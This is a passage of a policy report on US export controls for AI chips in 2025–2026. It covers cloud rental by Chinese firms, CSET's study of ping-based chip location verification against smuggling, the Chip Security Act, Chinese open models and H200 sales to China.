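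CSET had studied this gap in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a series that began in May 2023, two years before the rescission. Under the controls of the time, CSET advised the United States against stopping users in China from renting controlled chips, because doing so did not appear feasible and might have harmful consequences. The second part examined the narrower option of barring American cloud companies from supporting military, security or intelligence users in China.

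In January 2024 CSET again opposed a general restriction on American companies that rented computing power to Chinese customers. Its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, which listed Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen as contacts, gave as one reason that BIS had already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese cloud providers with their own data centres abroad. Since October 2023 these providers had needed a licence to buy controlled chips for those data centres.

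The AI Diffusion Rule restricted some rentals of computing power indirectly, through its control on model weights. If a Chinese company rented enough computing power from a cloud provider to train a controlled model, BIS would in certain cases presume that the provider was exporting the finished weights without a licence. Sheppard Mullin concluded that rescission would reopen the gap. CSET did not mention this consequence in its May 2025 newsletter, and its earlier advice suggests that it might not have considered losing a broad cloud restriction a serious mistake.

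Later evidence weakens one part of CSET's earlier case. When CSET began the series, renting seemed to be a limited problem. The version of the first part that CNAS (2023) published cited a media report about at least one Chinese user, and said renting might become common if the chips available in China fell far enough behind. By 2026, there were reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. That would increase China's access to advanced AI computing power by about 60 percent, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS. CSET's doubts about feasibility did not depend on the scale of renting, but the harm from leaving the gap open was now much greater.

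In its November 2026 regulation, BIS addressed the problem by controlling the chips that data centres buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already served such customers above that level had 90 days to obtain a licence to continue.

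BIS (2026) said the aim was to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Chinese companies can also rent from data centres inside the United States, which do not need an export licence to buy chips from American suppliers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had argued in May that the government should close both routes together, since restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese customers to use American ones. The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access.

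## CSET's later work on chip smuggling and AI exports

In 2026 CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, a detailed study of the diversion of chips to China, which the AI Diffusion Rule had tried to manage. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed ways to locate AI chips after export. They examined how to enforce the controls on China, not whether BIS should have rescinded the rule. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the findings for CSET.

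### How chips reach China

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them made in other countries, so US law enforcement has few chances to intercept a shipment. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Feldgoise told Tavenner that each of these sales creates an opportunity for smuggling.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputed this and described vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen. Tavenner cited an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

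Feldgoise treated such totals as very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, and the combined amount smuggled through them is a minimum for the total. If half of all smuggling remains hidden, the true total is twice that amount, and if 90 percent is hidden, it is ten times that amount.

The known cases are large. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that models smuggling volumes, US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through an intermediary. Bloomberg's reporting suggested that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Location checks are meant to reveal such discrepancies.

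BIS already looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. Feldgoise said that these methods catch smugglers but that the system was struggling with AI chips. He did not expect any system to stop smuggling completely, and saw the goal as finding and disrupting large smuggling rings.

### Seven ways to locate a chip

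The CSET researchers reviewed five categories of method, including geolocation, which has three main types. They judged each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Method | How it works | Met all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site and checks the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
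| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a record of the owner's chips | No |
| GPS-based geolocation | Satellite signals give the chip's position | No |
| Topology-based geolocation | The networks a chip connects to indicate where it is | No |
| Ping-based location verification | Trusted servers time signals to the chip and back | Yes |

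All five rejected methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Security matters because the chip's owner may be the smuggler. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner could stage a video inspection or use AI to generate the footage. An owner could also fake a GPS signal or route a chip's traffic through a network in another country. Having the owner mail in a chip would show only that the owner could still get hold of it.

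Ping-based verification is harder to fool because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must have come from within 200 kilometres. A server in Kuala Lumpur could not receive a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, in less than 25 milliseconds.

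A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply can confirm that the chip is near a server. A slow reply is less informative because network congestion also causes delay.

CSET put the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). At that resolution, BIS could tell Malaysia from mainland China but could not reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. The method also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not flag a Chinese company renting chips in an approved Malaysian data centre.

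Pings reach only chips that are switched on and connected. IAPS points out that the method gives limited visibility while chips are being shipped and warehoused, before they are installed. If a smuggler never connected a chip to the trusted servers, BIS would get no response showing that the chip was in China. A broken chip would not respond either, so someone would have to visit the site to find out which had happened.

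Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to a chip could extract its secret key. A computer in the approved country could then answer on behalf of a chip in China. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy.

To compare the two methods that passed, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This strongly favours pings on cost-effectiveness, but does not settle how much smuggling either method would prevent. Feldgoise said that the added cost of evading checks could deter some smugglers, but the size of the effect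 was "unknowable".

CSET concluded that the best approach would probably be a ping-based system with a few physical inspections. Feldgoise thought inspections would be especially useful for following up leads. The researchers recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that met all four criteria, rather than prescribe one technology.

### Checking chips after export and capping them beforehand

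The rule's country caps would have limited the damage from diversion whether or not BIS detected it. If smugglers had taken every chip BIS licensed for a Tier 2 country, China would have gained about 50,000 H100s from that country over three years, plus whatever front companies could collect through small orders. Location checks do not limit how many chips could be diverted, since a buyer in India can order 200,000 chips and BIS would learn of a diversion only after it happened.

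Location checks are much less of a burden on honest buyers, who can import as many chips as they like if they can show where the chips are. The checks could also cover the small orders that the rule exempted from licensing, because a front company's chips would still have to respond to a ping.

BIS could combine the two approaches, as it did in the rule when it set ceilings for national validated end users and asked how they would verify their chips' location.

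Feldgoise also said that leads from location checks would help BIS write more targeted rules. BIS could use evidence of where chips went missing to tighten controls on particular countries or resellers. Although he did not make the comparison himself, this would avoid some of the harm to relations with allies that he had feared from the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025.

### The Chip Security Act

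The proposed Chip Security Act would make location verification a legal requirement. The original bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require it for covered chips. That August, Feldgoise said in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that trackers "may make smugglers less likely to want to go down this route". In the October 2026 interview, he described the bill as an attempt to fix the weaknesses in enforcement.

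Lawmakers have since made the bill more flexible. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) accepted periodic audits, pings, and certifications by American companies that they still had secure control of their chips. It also let the commerce secretary approve other mechanisms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that allows a year to impose the requirement, twice as long as the original bill allowed.

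This flexibility resembles CSET's advice to let companies choose, but the bill sets a looser standard. Certification was not among the five categories CSET reviewed, and it depends on trusting the company. Certification may be reasonable for an American cloud provider running its own data centre, but it would do little to catch a company involved in smuggling.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner who expected an audit could move evidence beforehand. Commerce could fix this when it writes the detailed requirements.

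The chip industry's main objection has been feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. CSET's finding that ping-based verification already meets its criteria supports Foster on feasibility.

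John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, told Marketplace that mandatory tracking could backfire if the goal was to preserve American AI supremacy. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argued that passing the bill as part of the annual defence act was inhibiting debate.

In mid-November 2026 the bill was one of three chip security bills being considered for the Senate's defence act. Negotiations were continuing on 18 November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

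On 30 November, without waiting for Congress, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its location verification tool. It gave no date for the requirement. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. It relies on signed reports from the chips, which only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support, Voltgrid News reported. Buyers of older chips, including H100s and H200s, would need another way to verify their location.

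### BIS's budget and staff

Location checks would give BIS more leads, but officials would still have to investigate them. In 2025, the White House asked to increase BIS's budget by $122 million, more than half its existing size. The existing budget was therefore less than $244 million, under a tenth of the value of the chips in the alleged Supermicro scheme.

Staffing also affects legal exports. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarized an April Bloomberg article, to which Feldgoise contributed analysis, on how staff shortages, licensing bottlenecks and shifting policy at BIS could slow American efforts to sell more AI chips abroad. The bottleneck resembles the backlog Carnegie predicted, though it arose when BIS was not enforcing a worldwide licence requirement.

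Location checks would require inspections and investigations, which would draw on the same staff as licensing. But reliable evidence that a buyer's earlier chips had stayed in place could make its next license application easier to decide.

### Chinese models on American chips

The Trump administration made AI exports an explicit goal on 23 July 2025. Its AI Action Plan and an accompanying executive order called for selling American AI abroad as complete packages of chips, models and applications. The reasoning was similar to that in CSET's March 2025 submission.

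Two days later Foreign Affairs published an article by Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen on China's competing approach. According to CSET's *China’s Overlooked AI Strategy* (2025), the article examines how China's release of advanced open models was challenging US dominance and reshaping international influence. Its examples included DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own hardware, so China can gain foreign users without selling them chips.

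Daniels and Dohmen (2026) returned to the subject in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, which RAND, another research organization, published that March. They argued that the United States and China were increasingly competing for influence over the global AI ecosystem, and that national security was only one part of the contest. They noted that both governments' action plans called for open models, a shift for the United States away from closed ones.

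In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, a Fortune op-ed published on 21 November 2026, CSET's Sam Bresnick (2026) argued that the export policy faces a difficulty because the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A company in Brazil, for example, might rent Nvidia chips from an American provider and run a DeepSeek model on them. The sale would help American chip and cloud companies, but a Chinese developer would gain the user.

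This complicates David Sacks's argument that exports such as the Gulf deals would make American technology the global standard, since they may do so for chips but not for models. The caps would not necessarily have worked better. They would have reduced the computing power available in Tier 2 countries for both American and Chinese models, and BIS had no control over weights that Chinese companies published.

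Governments may also prefer open models because no foreign country can withdraw them. The White House cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, a decision it later reversed. In Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said the episode had led many countries to look at open-weight models as a more secure supply. CSET has also observed that many governments want to develop and control AI themselves for strategic autonomy. These governments may accept American chips but refuse a complete American package.

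China could weaken its own advantage. According to CNAS (2026), the draft export controls Beijing announced in mid-2026 signalled a possible retreat from its support for open-weight models.

### Selling chips to China

While the administration promoted exports to other countries, it relaxed the controls on China. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chip sales there. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory.

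Supporters of the new policy hoped that Chinese companies would keep relying on American chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that the sales would help Chinese firms train leading models in the short term without changing China's drive to build its own supply chain. Bresnick took a similar position in a Perry World House op-ed. According to CSET's summary, he argued that relaxing the restrictions would undermine America's long-term technological advantage.

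CSET's research on chipmaking equipment supports part of this case. Using 2025 data, CSET found that Chinese toolmakers were steadily gaining market share in fabrication tools, although lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon, remained one of their weakest areas. China was thus building alternatives before the H200 policy began, and Beijing has since limited how many H200s its companies can import.

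*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 for shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. The stockpile has as much computing power as twelve Tier 2 countries combined could have received through 2027 under the AI Diffusion Rule's basic caps.

### US policy in December 2026

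The administration has not replaced the rule's tiers and caps. According to news reports in early 2026, officials were considering new global rules for AI chips, but the Commerce Department said it would not revive the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's November regulation instead targets data centres serving Chinese customers and a few countries with a high risk of diversion. Nvidia has said it will apply the new remote-access rules worldwide and supports legislation to give them a firmer legal basis.

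Congress may push for tighter export controls. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the subject when he met Chinese President Xi Jinping in September. Democrats will control the next Congress. The Senate Banking Committee called Huang to testify on export controls on 3 December.
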